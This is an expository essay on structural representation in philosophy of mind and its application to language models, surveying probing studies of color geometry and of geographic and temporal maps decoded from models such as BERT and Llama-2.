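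In 1996, Robert Cummins described a toy car that needs no reasoner to steer it. The car carries a card with a winding slot cut into it. As the car rolls forward, its rear axle pulls the card along, and a pin running in the slot turns the front wheels. The car has no sensors, but if the slot bends where the track bends, the car reaches the end without touching the sides. Cummins thought isomorphism was enough for representation, which would make the card represent every track it fits. According to Nirshberg and Shapiro's *Structural and indicator representations* (2020), he tried to narrow this down by considering the function for which a system produces a representation on a given occasion.

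In 2004, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie wanted to explain how content could affect behavior. If a cell in a frog's brain represents flies because it fires when flies are near, its content depends on a relation to something outside the frog, and it is hard to see how that relation could move the frog's tongue. But the structure of a brain state is inside the frog and can have effects there. O'Brien and Opie therefore based content on second-order isomorphism, the kind of match that Shepard and Chipman looked for in people's memories of US states. Since a structure matches many things, they added that the system's dispositions to behave determine which of them it represents.

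William Ramsey asked in 2007 what a state has to do to count as a representation. He argued that a detector, such as the frog's fly cell, is only a link in a causal chain in which a fly triggers the cell and the cell triggers the tongue. A map does more because it stands in for the territory. Ramsey thought that neural-network theories of the mind mostly describe detectors, and that their defenders were therefore wrong to speak of representations.

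Nirshberg and Shapiro use a thermostat to illustrate a gap in O'Brien and Opie's explanation of behavior. The thermostat's metal strip bends as the room temperature changes, which switches the furnace on or off. If we fix the strip in one shape, that shape still controls the furnace, whatever the temperature. The strip's shape therefore affects the furnace, but the match between its shape and the temperature seems to add nothing to the explanation.

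Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, avoid this problem by explaining a system's success instead of its behavior. They adopt a standard account of causation, on which X causes Y if an intervention that changes only X would change Y. Here X is how closely an internal structure matches its target, and Y is how well the system does its task. The match causes success if degrading it makes the system do worse and improving it makes the system do better. They expect this to hold only up to a point, because a map with too much detail takes too long to use.

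### Place cells and the shortest route

These philosophers' favorite example is place cells, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire mainly when the rat is in one part of a familiar space, such as the top right corner of a box. This correspondence between cells and places isn't enough to make the cells a map. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever its "corner" cell fires, without comparing that cell with any other. The cells' positions in the brain don't form a map either, since cells for nearby places needn't be near each other.

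The relevant relation between place cells is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, probably because they fire one after another whenever the rat walks by. When the rat is resting, its place cells also fire offline, without being driven by its current location, in sequences that correspond to routes. Some sequences retrace a route the rat has taken, while others trace a route ahead to a place where it has found food or has just seen someone put food.

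Suppose the rat plans by running through several such sequences and following the one that finishes first. In an invented example, one corridor to the food is 80 cm long and another is 110 cm long, and activity passes from cell to cell at 1 millisecond per centimeter. The sequences take 80 and 110 milliseconds, so the rat chooses the shorter corridor. If a weakened connection makes the first sequence take 120 milliseconds, every cell still fires in the right order, but the rat chooses the longer corridor and walks an extra 30 cm. If the first sequence slowed only to 100 milliseconds, the rat would still choose correctly here, but an error of that size could make it choose wrongly between routes closer in length. The more closely the delays match the distances, the more often the rat will find the shortest route.

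We can change the match only by changing the map or the maze, so a critic may say that the map alone explains whether the rat succeeds. We can test this by leaving the connection weak and adding a barrier that lengthens the first corridor to 120 cm. The rat's cells fire as before and it makes the same choice, which is now correct. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give this kind of answer. The internal map determines what the rat does, but the rat's success depends on how well the map fits the maze.

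Part of this story is still conjecture. Researchers have recorded the sequences that run ahead to food, but the rule of choosing the shortest one is a simplification. In most models, activity spreads outward from the goal's cell across the whole network at once. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski only imagine the decisive experiment, which would distort the map by degrees and measure how much worse the rat navigates.

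### Exploited correspondence

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the most detailed account of what it takes for a system to use a structural correspondence, in which a relation V among internal states matches a relation H among things in the world. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argued that such a correspondence can help determine what the states represent only if the system uses it, which requires that it be usable.

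In the rat, V might be "activates within 10 milliseconds of" and H might be "is within 10 cm of". Shea treats the exact match as an idealization, because an approximate match can still explain why a rat finds nearly the best route.

Correspondences in this sense are everywhere, so Shea adds a condition on each relation. The system's processing must respond to V systematically, meaning in the same way whichever pair of states V holds between. H must matter to the tasks the system performs. A correspondence that meets both conditions is exploitable. If it also directly helps to explain how the system succeeds at those tasks, it is an exploited correspondence, and V holding between two states represents H holding between the corresponding things. By this standard, the co-activation of two place cells represents that the two corresponding places are close together.

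Williams turns these requirements into two questions about a language model. The first is whether later processing responds to the internal relations (causal sensitivity), and the second is whether performance depends on how well those relations match the external ones (success relevance).

Causal sensitivity rules out matches that have no effect inside the system. For example, your neurons probably differ slightly in color, and under some mapping these differences mirror a relation among the objects in your kitchen. The color differences don't represent that relation, because nothing in your brain responds to a neuron's color.

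The honeybee's dance also fails this condition, though less obviously. A returning bee dances at an angle that shows the direction of nectar, and similar angles indicate similar directions, so the set of dances mirrors the set of directions. But a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with other dances. Shea concludes that the dances form an organized set of signs but not a structural representation.

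The map in Llama-2 could turn out to be like the bee dances. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the probe put the places on a single map, but causal sensitivity requires some step inside the model to respond to how the activations for two places are related.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, points out that attention is suited to using relations between vectors. An attention head computes a number from two tokens' vectors, based on how they are related, and this number determines how much information passes from one token to the other. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. Attention makes causal sensitivity to such relations possible, but only interventions on particular models can show whether they compare cities by location.

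Success relevance rules out matches with things that don't affect how well the system performs. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances between asteroids in a faraway galaxy. Suppose the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, so that the match passes the first test. If the asteroids drifted apart, the match would get worse, but the frog would catch just as many flies.

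Shea's demand for a direct explanation also excludes some rivals that match more closely. Suppose the delays between a rat's place cells matched differences in brightness across the arena even better than they matched distances. Distance would still be the better candidate for what the delays represent, because distance makes one route shorter than another. Brightness could help explain the rat's success only by varying with distance. So the closest match isn't necessarily the one that counts as representation. Shea suggests asking which match would most change the chance of success if we made it slightly better or worse.

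The same question arises about whether a model's activations represent cities or the statistics of their names. If the match with the statistics directly explains the model's success, and the cities matter only because they shaped those statistics, then the activations represent the statistics. They have distal content, and represent the cities themselves, if the match with the cities directly explains the success. Which explanation is right depends on what counts as success for a system that predicts text.

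### Information without structure

Jacqueline Harding proposed a different test for language models in 2023. Under this test, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. As Williams explains, Harding checks for use by intervening on the activity and observing the effects. Harding and Shea therefore agree that a successful probe is not enough to show that a model represents a property.

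Structural representation requires a model to use the relations between its representations, which Harding's criteria do not. Suppose a model gives each city an arbitrary code, and its later layers look up the latitude for each code. If we replace the code for Oslo with the code for Rome, the model will give Rome's latitude when asked about Oslo. This shows that it uses the information in the code. But the relations between the codes don't affect its answers, so the codes could meet Harding's criteria without being a structural representation of latitude.

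A structural resemblance can also be useful when it carries no information about the thing it resembles. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail carries no information about Churchill because he had no influence on it, but someone who noticed the likeness could still measure the trail to compare the length of Churchill's nose with the distance between his eyes.

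Researchers often change one activation and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the information the activation carries, but, as Williams notes, it doesn't show that the model responds to relations between activations. To test that, an experimenter has to change those relations, ideally while preserving the information each activation carries about its own city.

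### Are maps just elaborate detectors?

Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that structural representations differ from detectors only in degree. They imagine a scale with a spring that stretches in steps, 1 cm for each full gram. Its lengths preserve the order of weights, if coarsely, so they correspond structurally to weight. The same is true of springs that move only every 2, 4, 8 or 16 g. The last spring in the series moves only once, at 100 kg. It has two lengths and works as a switch, yet it still preserves order. If the first spring represents weight through its structure, Nirshberg and Shapiro see no reason to deny that the last one does too.

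Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had offered a way to tell the two apart. If a thermostat's strip were scrambled so that its shape at 33° was closer to its shape at 17° than to its shape at 34°, the room would stay comfortable as long as each shape still put the furnace in the right state for its temperature. But scrambling the distances on a map would get a traveler lost. Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that this neglects how use helps determine which relations count as a resemblance. One might say, for instance, that the shapes for 33° and 34° are still alike because the furnace reacts to them in the same way.

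Shea blocks this move by requiring V to exist independently of how later processing reacts to each state. Without that requirement, the arbitrary city codes would count as a map of latitude as soon as later layers assigned similar latitudes to Oslo and Helsinki. Any set of states could acquire any structure this way, which would bring back much of the triviality Newman complained of.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, thinks the two sides are using different definitions. He sets out five, from loose to strict. The loosest requires only that a structural match explain how a system uses its individual states, so simple detectors qualify. The next requires the system to use relations between states, which excludes many detectors. A cricket, for example, has a cell that fires faster when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the "on" rate is 50 times the "off"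 rate, and we raise it to 100 times without changing when the cell turns on or what its firing causes. The cricket would escape as often as before, so the relation between the two rates isn't helping it.

This also weakens the argument from the springs. Even the finest scale reads one length at a time, so on Shea's account no spring in the series is a structural representation. Maley would reject Shea's distinction, since he counts an ordinary liquid thermometer as a structural representation. Mallory accepts the distinction and treats the thermometer's ordered scale as an analog format, which becomes structural representation only when some operation acts on the relations.

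Mechanisms that use relations still differ in degree. According to one hypothesis, the brain registers that yellowness and roundness belong to the same object by synchronizing the firing of the cells for the two properties, and other cells detect the timing. As Artiga notes, this would meet Shea's requirements, although the relation only ever means "same object". The rat's map supports more kinds of computation and works offline, so it also satisfies Artiga's two strictest definitions.

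### Does use do all the work?

Nirshberg and Shapiro also question what resemblance contributes once a theory requires that a system use the structure. A simple map of Madison might also match the layout of Waterbury, an amusement park or an office floor. It guides a visitor around Madison only if the visitor already takes it to be a map of Madison. Likewise, what a thermostat's strip does depends on how it is used, and one installed in a washing machine won't keep a room warm. They argue that if how a system uses a structure determines what it represents, resemblance is no longer as central as its defenders claimed, and a set of detectors might work just as well.

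They are right that use has to select the target, but that doesn't mean use explains the success. In the corridor example, the rat always follows the sequence that finishes first, so it always uses the map in the same way. But whether it finds the shortest route depends on how well the delays match the distances.

Artiga accepts that structural matches help cause success, but doubts that they are what makes something a representation. Detectors also depend on some kind of match, so the rat's map may seem a clearer case only because the rat can use it to deal with places other than where it is. The features in his stricter definitions also don't reliably occur together. For example, an animal's daily clock can keep time for days without light, so even a detector can work offline.

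This doubt is about which states count as representations. What a state represents is a separate question, and resemblance can help answer it where detection can't. Suppose a new cell joined the rat's network, with connections to other place cells but no tendency to fire at any location. Shea holds that it would represent the place its connections pick out, with the other cells as anchors. Most of those other cells represent their places partly because they fire there, but a text-trained model has no cells that fire when it is at a particular place.

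## Color similarities in text-trained models

A text-trained model receives no visual input. If the similarities among its activations for color words match those among the colors themselves, the match must come from text, much as people blind from birth learn which colors are alike from what others say. Color is convenient to test because CIELAB provides distances between colors, which can be compared with the distances between the model's activations.

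### Eighteen color words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues made this comparison for three language models. BERT and RoBERTa had learned to fill in hidden words, and ELECTRA had learned to spot words that another network had swapped in. The researchers placed color words in CIELAB using a study in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 color chips. They kept the 18 most common names, from "red" and "blue" to "maroon" and "aqua", and gave each one the average coordinates of the chips people had used it for.

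A model's activation for "red" depends on the sentence around it. Abdou and colleagues therefore put every color word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", and averaged the activations. They chose objects that come in many colors, so that the activation for "yellow", for example, would not be influenced by typically yellow objects such as bananas.

They first ranked the 153 pairs of words by similarity, once in the model and once in CIELAB, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This measure considers every two pairs and equals the share that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the best layers, τ was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A τ of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. The match disappeared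 when the researchers shuffled the colors, so it was real, but it came mostly from broad groups. Both spaces placed "violet" near "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" and "gray", but they did not consistently agree on the order within such groups.

Larger versions of BERT matched CIELAB better than small ones, whose best scores were as low as 0.08. But fastText, a static word embedding, scored 0.23, so a model can achieve most of this match without processing sentences.

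The second analysis gave much higher numbers. Abdou and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the CIELAB coordinates of each chip, and scored it by the variance it explained on held-out chips minus the variance it explained after they shuffled the coordinates. The best scores were 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. However, because a chip has no activation of its own, they averaged the activations for the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. If 30 people called a chip "blue" and 21 called it "turquoise", its vector was 30 parts "blue" to 21 parts "turquoise". A linear probe can recover these proportions and predict the color from them. It could do this with almost any 18 distinct vectors, however they were arranged, so much of the score may come from how people named the chips. Consistent with this, simple co-occurrence counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, nearly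 as high as BERT.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) arranges RoBERTa's activations for about 20 color words in three dimensions, preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The resulting layout roughly resembles the CIELAB color space. The study doesn't use a linear probe, because a linear fit distorts distances and easily overfits with so few words.

Warm colors such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than blues and greens in all the models that Abdou and colleagues tested. They suspect that this comes from how people talk about color. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that people communicate warm colors more efficiently than cool ones, and that the objects that stand out to people also tend to be warm-colored. Listeners need fewer guesses to find the right color chip when they hear the name of a warm color. Abdou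 and colleagues estimated this number for each chip and found that the probe did worse on chips that were harder to guess, but the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.17.

Color words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, and words that modify many different nouns matched better. Words that appeared more often in direct statements of an object's color, such as "the banana is yellow", had no clear advantage.

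### From "dark green" to "mysterious skyscape"

Most of those 18 words are plain color terms. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on about 950,000 color names from a website where people make them up, such as "mathematically perfect purple" and "mysterious skyscape". They also rated each name for subjectivity and concreteness. The match with color space was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. Among the yellows, names about the sun scored 0.81 and names about bananas 0.74, but a single probe for sun, banana and taxi names together scored only 0.45.

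The same models did well at comparing colors. Given nine examples and the sentence "Rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", they had to supply the missing word, "darker". The test used 81 comparatives, and the models often ranked the right one first, even for subjective color names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models retain some structure from language but cannot translate it into color. Alternatively, the models may have earned a good part of their score just by favoring common comparatives such as "darker".

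In 2026, Loyola and colleagues tested newer models and more languages. Five of their six models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, were trained only on text, and the sixth was also trained on images. They gave the models color descriptions written by speakers of ten languages, along with invented names in six languages, and used CKA to compare the activations with CIELAB. Most scores were between 0 and 0.2. Scores peaked in the early layers and, for English descriptions, fell by about 80% by the last layer. Descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", had higher peak scores (0.31 to 0.41) than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal" (0.07 to 0.10).

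In several models, the peak came before the first layer, when the activation for a description is just the average of its tokens' fixed vectors. At that point, "dark green" and "light green" are close largely because both contain "green".

Loyola and colleagues also compared the geometries for pairs of languages, using descriptions of the same colors. Agreement ranged from about 0.15 to 0.7. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language that is partly shared across languages, rather than a geometry of color perception. The low scores against CIELAB support the claim that the geometry is not perceptual, but the gap between those scores and the cross-language scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Descriptions in two languages share features that CIELAB lacks, including tokens and similar ways of modifying a name. We would therefore expect the languages to agree more with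 each other than with CIELAB even if both languages reflected perception equally well.

### Why good classification doesn't require a good match

Despite the weak match, a probe on Mistral's activations sorted descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Both results can hold because a probe can ignore other information in the activations, such as that an orange is also a fruit, while distances reflect all of it. Sorting also needs only one boundary, so even perfect accuracy would not show whether orange lies closer to red than to green. A probe can do well simply by learning that "green" and "blue" are cool words.

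Loyola and colleagues argue that accuracy nevertheless rises and falls with the match to CIELAB across layers. Their main example is a correlation of 0.70 for Llama 3.1 on the invented names. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant. Mistral was also most accurate at layer 6, although its match to CIELAB peaked at layer 0.

Removing other information can make the color structure easier to see. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave sentences containing color names to an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. They left out pale colors and some outliers, and kept only the three directions along which the vectors varied most. The names formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The spacing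 matched less well than the order, and Modell and colleagues call it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop are proportional to differences in hue.

### Asking models to rate colors

Researchers can also ask a chatbot how similar two colors are, as they would ask a person. This measures the model's behavior, and a model could give humanlike answers even if its activations aren't arranged like the color wheel.

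Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, collected ratings for 14 colors from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after giving each model three human ratings as examples. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.89 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for the other two. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used 93 colors and ratings from 426 people with typical color vision. Besides correlating the ratings, they tried to match the two sets of colors blindly, from the pattern of similarities alone:

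| Compared with typical viewers | Rank correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would get 1.1% of the colors right. CIELAB's poor result means people's ratings differ from it in the details, so even a model whose color similarities exactly matched people's would not score perfectly against CIELAB.

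GPT-4's result is weak evidence that a model can learn color similarities from text. OpenAI also trained it on images, although Marjieh and colleagues doubt that this explains its lead over the earlier models, because it improved as much on musical pitch. Both teams also gave the models colors as codes such as #FF0000, which list the amounts of red, green and blue. Simple distances between those amounts cannot explain the blind match, as the last row of the table shows, but a model could have learned a better formula. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's activations and leave open whether the activations have the same structure as its ratings.

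### Models that learn from images

Image-trained models learn about color from pixels, so they show what a model can learn without relying on descriptions. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 of them with a model of human color naming in which a color can be partly red and partly brown, controlling for distance in CIELAB to isolate what naming adds. The two best models, with correlations of about 0.46, were trained only to fill in missing parts of pictures. Models trained to match pictures with text had correlations between −0.03 and 0.28. The training task may not be the cause of this difference, because the models also differed in training data and size, but a model evidently does not need to learn from words to match the way people name colors.

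Models trained on captioned pictures also do poorly with abstract words. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, had 162 such models choose a color for each of 100 words. The models resembled people on foods and plants, but often chose the same blue for abstract words. People did not always base their choices on the objects' colors. Spanish speakers mostly chose yellow for "tractor", probably because of a popular song about a yellow tractor.

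### The viewer inside CIELAB

CIELAB describes how surfaces look to people, and people enter the calculation at the start. The coordinates of a surface come from three sums over the wavelengths of light, λ. The first is

X = k Σ S(λ) R(λ) x̄(λ)

Here S is the light falling on the surface, and R is the surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects at each wavelength. The constant k sets the scale. The curve x̄ comes from experiments in the 1920s in which people adjusted a mixture of three lights until it matched a given light. The other two sums use two more curves from the same experiments. Further formulas stretch the space so that colors the same distance apart look roughly equally different.

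Two surfaces with quite different reflectances can produce the same three sums, in which case they look identical in that light and CIELAB puts them at the same point. The hue circle also depends on viewers. Wavelengths run in a line from violet to red, but people find violet and red somewhat alike, which bends the line toward a circle. The loop that Modell and colleagues found in color names therefore follows human vision rather than wavelength.

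The structure of color similarities depends on the viewers' color vision. Kawakita and colleagues also collected ratings from 257 people with red–green color blindness. Blind matching paired only 7.5% of their colors correctly with those of typical viewers, and it paired their colors with GPT-4's no better than chance. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that models that take in images also default to typical color vision. When asked to put 15 colored caps in order of hue, leading models gave the order that typical viewers give. When told to answer as a red-blind person, they usually gave the order of a green-blind person instead.

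### What color words could represent

If a text-trained model's color geometry has distal content, that content depends on what colors are. Color physicalists identify a color with a type of reflectance. Surfaces have their reflectances whether or not anyone looks at them, but the similarities in CIELAB depend on how human eyes group those reflectances. On the physicalist view, an activation could represent a surface as red, but distances between activations would not represent how alike the reflectances are in themselves.

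A physicalist could reply that scenes contain some of this structure anyway. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also reports an experiment based on how often two colors appear within four pixels of each other in photographs. Arranging the colors by these counts, without using any text, again gives a layout roughly like CIELAB, perhaps because nearby pixels often show the same surface under slightly different shading. Human vision still influences the result somewhat, since cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

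Dispositionalists hold that to be red is to be disposed to look red to typical viewers in ordinary light. On this view, colors are similar when things that have them look similar, so CIELAB approximates the structure of the colors themselves. Relationalists add that a surface can have one color for typical viewers and another for color-blind ones, so the models' geometry would represent the colors that surfaces have for typical viewers. Eliminativists hold that nothing is really colored, so the geometry could represent only people's experiences or their ability to tell surfaces apart.

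All of these candidates are distal, because surfaces, viewers and experiences lie outside the text. So even though color similarity depends on perceivers, it doesn't follow that a model represents only words. The way speakers divide colors into named categories is a more serious rival. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) attributes these categories to both shared perception and conventions that vary between languages. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboj*) and dark blue (*sinij*). Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed this division when it named colors in Russian, although it received the same color codes as in English.

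The color coordinates that Abdou and colleagues used are averages over chips that people had named, so they cannot separate perception from naming. A comparison of Russian and English could, because Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboj*) and dark blue (*sinij*). If a model's activations for the Russian words lie much farther apart than those for "light blue" and "dark blue", when each distance is measured relative to other pairs of colors that look equally different, the geometry follows the names rather than the look of the colors.

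## Maps and timelines decoded from text-trained models

Places and dates provide a cleaner test than colors of whether a model trained on text can mirror a structure that exists independently of any perceiver, because similarities between colors depend partly on human eyes. Coordinates and years are also recorded for tens of thousands of names, far more than the 18 words in the first color experiment.

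### Maps from word counts

Researchers were drawing maps from text well before large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) started from the idea that newspapers mention nearby cities in similar contexts. They chose 50 large US cities and sampled three to five million words from each of three newspapers. For each newspaper, they counted how often every word appeared in every paragraph, compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word, and computed the cosine between the vectors for each pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities in a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

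This procedure never used the true coordinates, yet one axis of the resulting maps correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a map from its mirror image. The maps were also crude compared with those of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a blank sheet. The average positions they marked correlated with the real ones at above 0.8.

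News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look alike only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within five words of each other in a trillion-word collection. The correlations were still 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) recovered the layout of the fictional Middle Earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

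In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested whether language models do better. They put the names of 3,527 cities into sentences such as "He lives in X" and fitted linear probes to activations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On held-out cities, the average error ranged from about 3,100 to 4,500 km, compared with at least about 6,900 km when they shuffled the coordinates. The probes could usually find the right continent but little more. Word2Vec, a static word embedding, had an error of about 3,400 km, and only the larger version of BERT beat it.

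That comparison favored Word2Vec in one respect, because it was trained on at least 30 times as much text as BERT. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, which suggested that the text contained more geographic information than these models had learned.

### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that weak result to the small size of the models, which had at most 345 million parameters (adjustable weights). They tested three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the open Pythia family. All of these models were pretrained, and the study fitted only the probes.

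For each layer, they fitted a ridge-regression probe (the penalized linear formula described earlier) to the activations at each name's last token. The table gives R² on held-out names for a layer 60% of the way through the network.

| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
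| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. It was much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia, probably because Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely raised R², so a weighted sum of the activations can extract most of this information.

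Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made little difference to the scores, so Llama-2 apparently produces location information whenever it reads a place name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. However, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

The New York results were poor, and detail at this scale is still difficult for some newer models. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe locations in Los Angeles or London from their coordinates. Before further training, two of the three scored below a baseline that picked a description at random, and the third scored only slightly above it. However, the scoring compared the models' wording with descriptions from Airbnb listings, so the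 low scores may partly reflect differences in style.

When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries, the error on the world map more than doubled, but the same kind of test barely raised the error on the timelines. On their error measure, where guessing scores 0.5, holding out a century of historical figures raised the error for Llama-2-70B only from 0.115 to 0.119. Holding out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. Holding out a century was an easier test because the probe usually still had examples from the centuries on either side.

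In another test, they held out a whole type of place, such as natural landmarks, and the error on the world map rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. Llama-2 therefore seems to use roughly the same directions for the locations of cities and lakes. Transfer between types of artwork was weaker, with the error rising from 0.159 to 0.271.

### States, decades and numerals

A latitude probe tests only for latitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses a probe that searches for any smooth function of a place's coordinates that a weighted sum of activations can predict. In Llama-2-7B, the best such function for US places was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Modell then recombined the functions so that each was close to zero in as many places as possible, and many of the resulting functions picked out single states. For songs, films and books, the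 best function was almost exactly the release year, and the recombined functions picked out decades.

Functions that pick out states are consistent with the worry that Llama-2 stores only which region each place belongs to, and that the probe assembles the map. But they are also consistent with a continuous map that bends through many dimensions of activation space, because a linear cut can separate one region of a bent sheet from the rest. Modell's recombination also favors functions with a narrow range. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect something between a list of regions and a smooth map, where the model locates each place by mixing nearby reference points at several scales.

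The clearest timelines come from years written as numerals. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. According to *The Other Mind* (2025), which covers ten models, early layers space years roughly logarithmically and deeper layers arrange them around a reference time. The ordering of numerals is weak evidence that a model represents time, though, because a model could order "1912" and "1950" as numbers without connecting either to any event.

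Some structure also appears without a fitted probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used models that turn a whole text into one vector. They took two pairs of places from opposite ends of the map, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added the differences to get an axis. Ranking other places along such an axis gave a Kendall's τ of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. Two pairs of places don't determine the order of the others, so that order must already have been in the vectors.

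The same method put days of news in order between the dates that defined the axis, but failed outside that range. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis followed changes in what the news was about rather than a general scale of time.

### A baseline without a language model

If shifting topics can produce a timeline, simpler summaries of text might contain the same structure that probes find in Llama-2. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide places and historical figures. It replaced the activation for each name with the average of its words' vectors from a static word embedding, which ignores word order and context. The same kind of probe, tested on the same held-out names, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

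Some names make location easy to decode because they include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". About a quarter of the worldwide places had such names. But ordinary vocabulary also varies with location. Barenholtz measured how similar the vectors of about 16,000 common words, excluding a list of geographic terms, were to the vectors of the place names. Places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places farther west were closer to the names of American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". The strongest correlation between a place's similarity to a word and one of its coordinates was 0.45.

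Two places with the same name get the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also used entity vectors, which are fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, based on the words around links to each article and the articles it is linked with. The table compares entity vectors with language models on the places and people that have one. GloVe is a static word embedding, and the paired R² values are for latitude and longitude.

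| | R², coordinates | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have nearly the same R² as Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on people. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors. R² squares each error, so a few very large misses can outweigh many small improvements. Pythia probably puts most places much closer to their true locations than the entity vectors do, but gets some badly wrong.

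### Knowing the country and knowing the place

A predictor can reach a high R² on these datasets with only coarse information about place or time. Barenholtz found that placing everything at the average position of its country, the shortcut Gurnee and Tegmark worried about, would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. A predictor that knows only the century in which someone died would reach 1.00 to two decimal places, because the deaths span nearly 3,000 years.

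Barenholtz measured what the probes capture beyond this by subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlating the remainders. A predictor that used only the country would score 0. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no language model or word average scored above 0.12 for year of death. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from placing names in the right country or century, which richer word associations would also improve.

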